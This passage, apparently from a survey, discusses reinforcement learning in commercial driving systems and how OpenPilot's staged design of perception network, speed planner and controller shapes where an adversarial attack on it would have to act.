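Reinforcement learning may already have a place in commercial vehicles. In *Exploring applications of deep reinforcement learning for real-world autonomous driving systems*, Talpaert, Sobh and colleagues (2019) give the example of the path-planning system of Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, but add that most research was still confined to toy problems in simulators such as TORCS and CARLA. A learned planner is also a different target for attack from an agent that turns pixels into steering, because other software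 interprets the camera image first.

OpenPilot, a production system, divides driving into separate steps. In the version that Zhou, Chen and colleagues attacked, one large network turns the camera image into 6,472 numbers that describe the lane lines, the vehicles ahead and the car's own motion. For cruise control, a planner uses these numbers to calculate several possible speed profiles and chooses the one with the lowest speed and risk. A feedback controller then sets the throttle and brake. This design has no action values to reorder or action probabilities to shift, so an attacker would have to distort an estimate, such as the distance to the next car, by enough to change the plan. OpenPilot may not be typical, since most manufacturers do not publish their designs.
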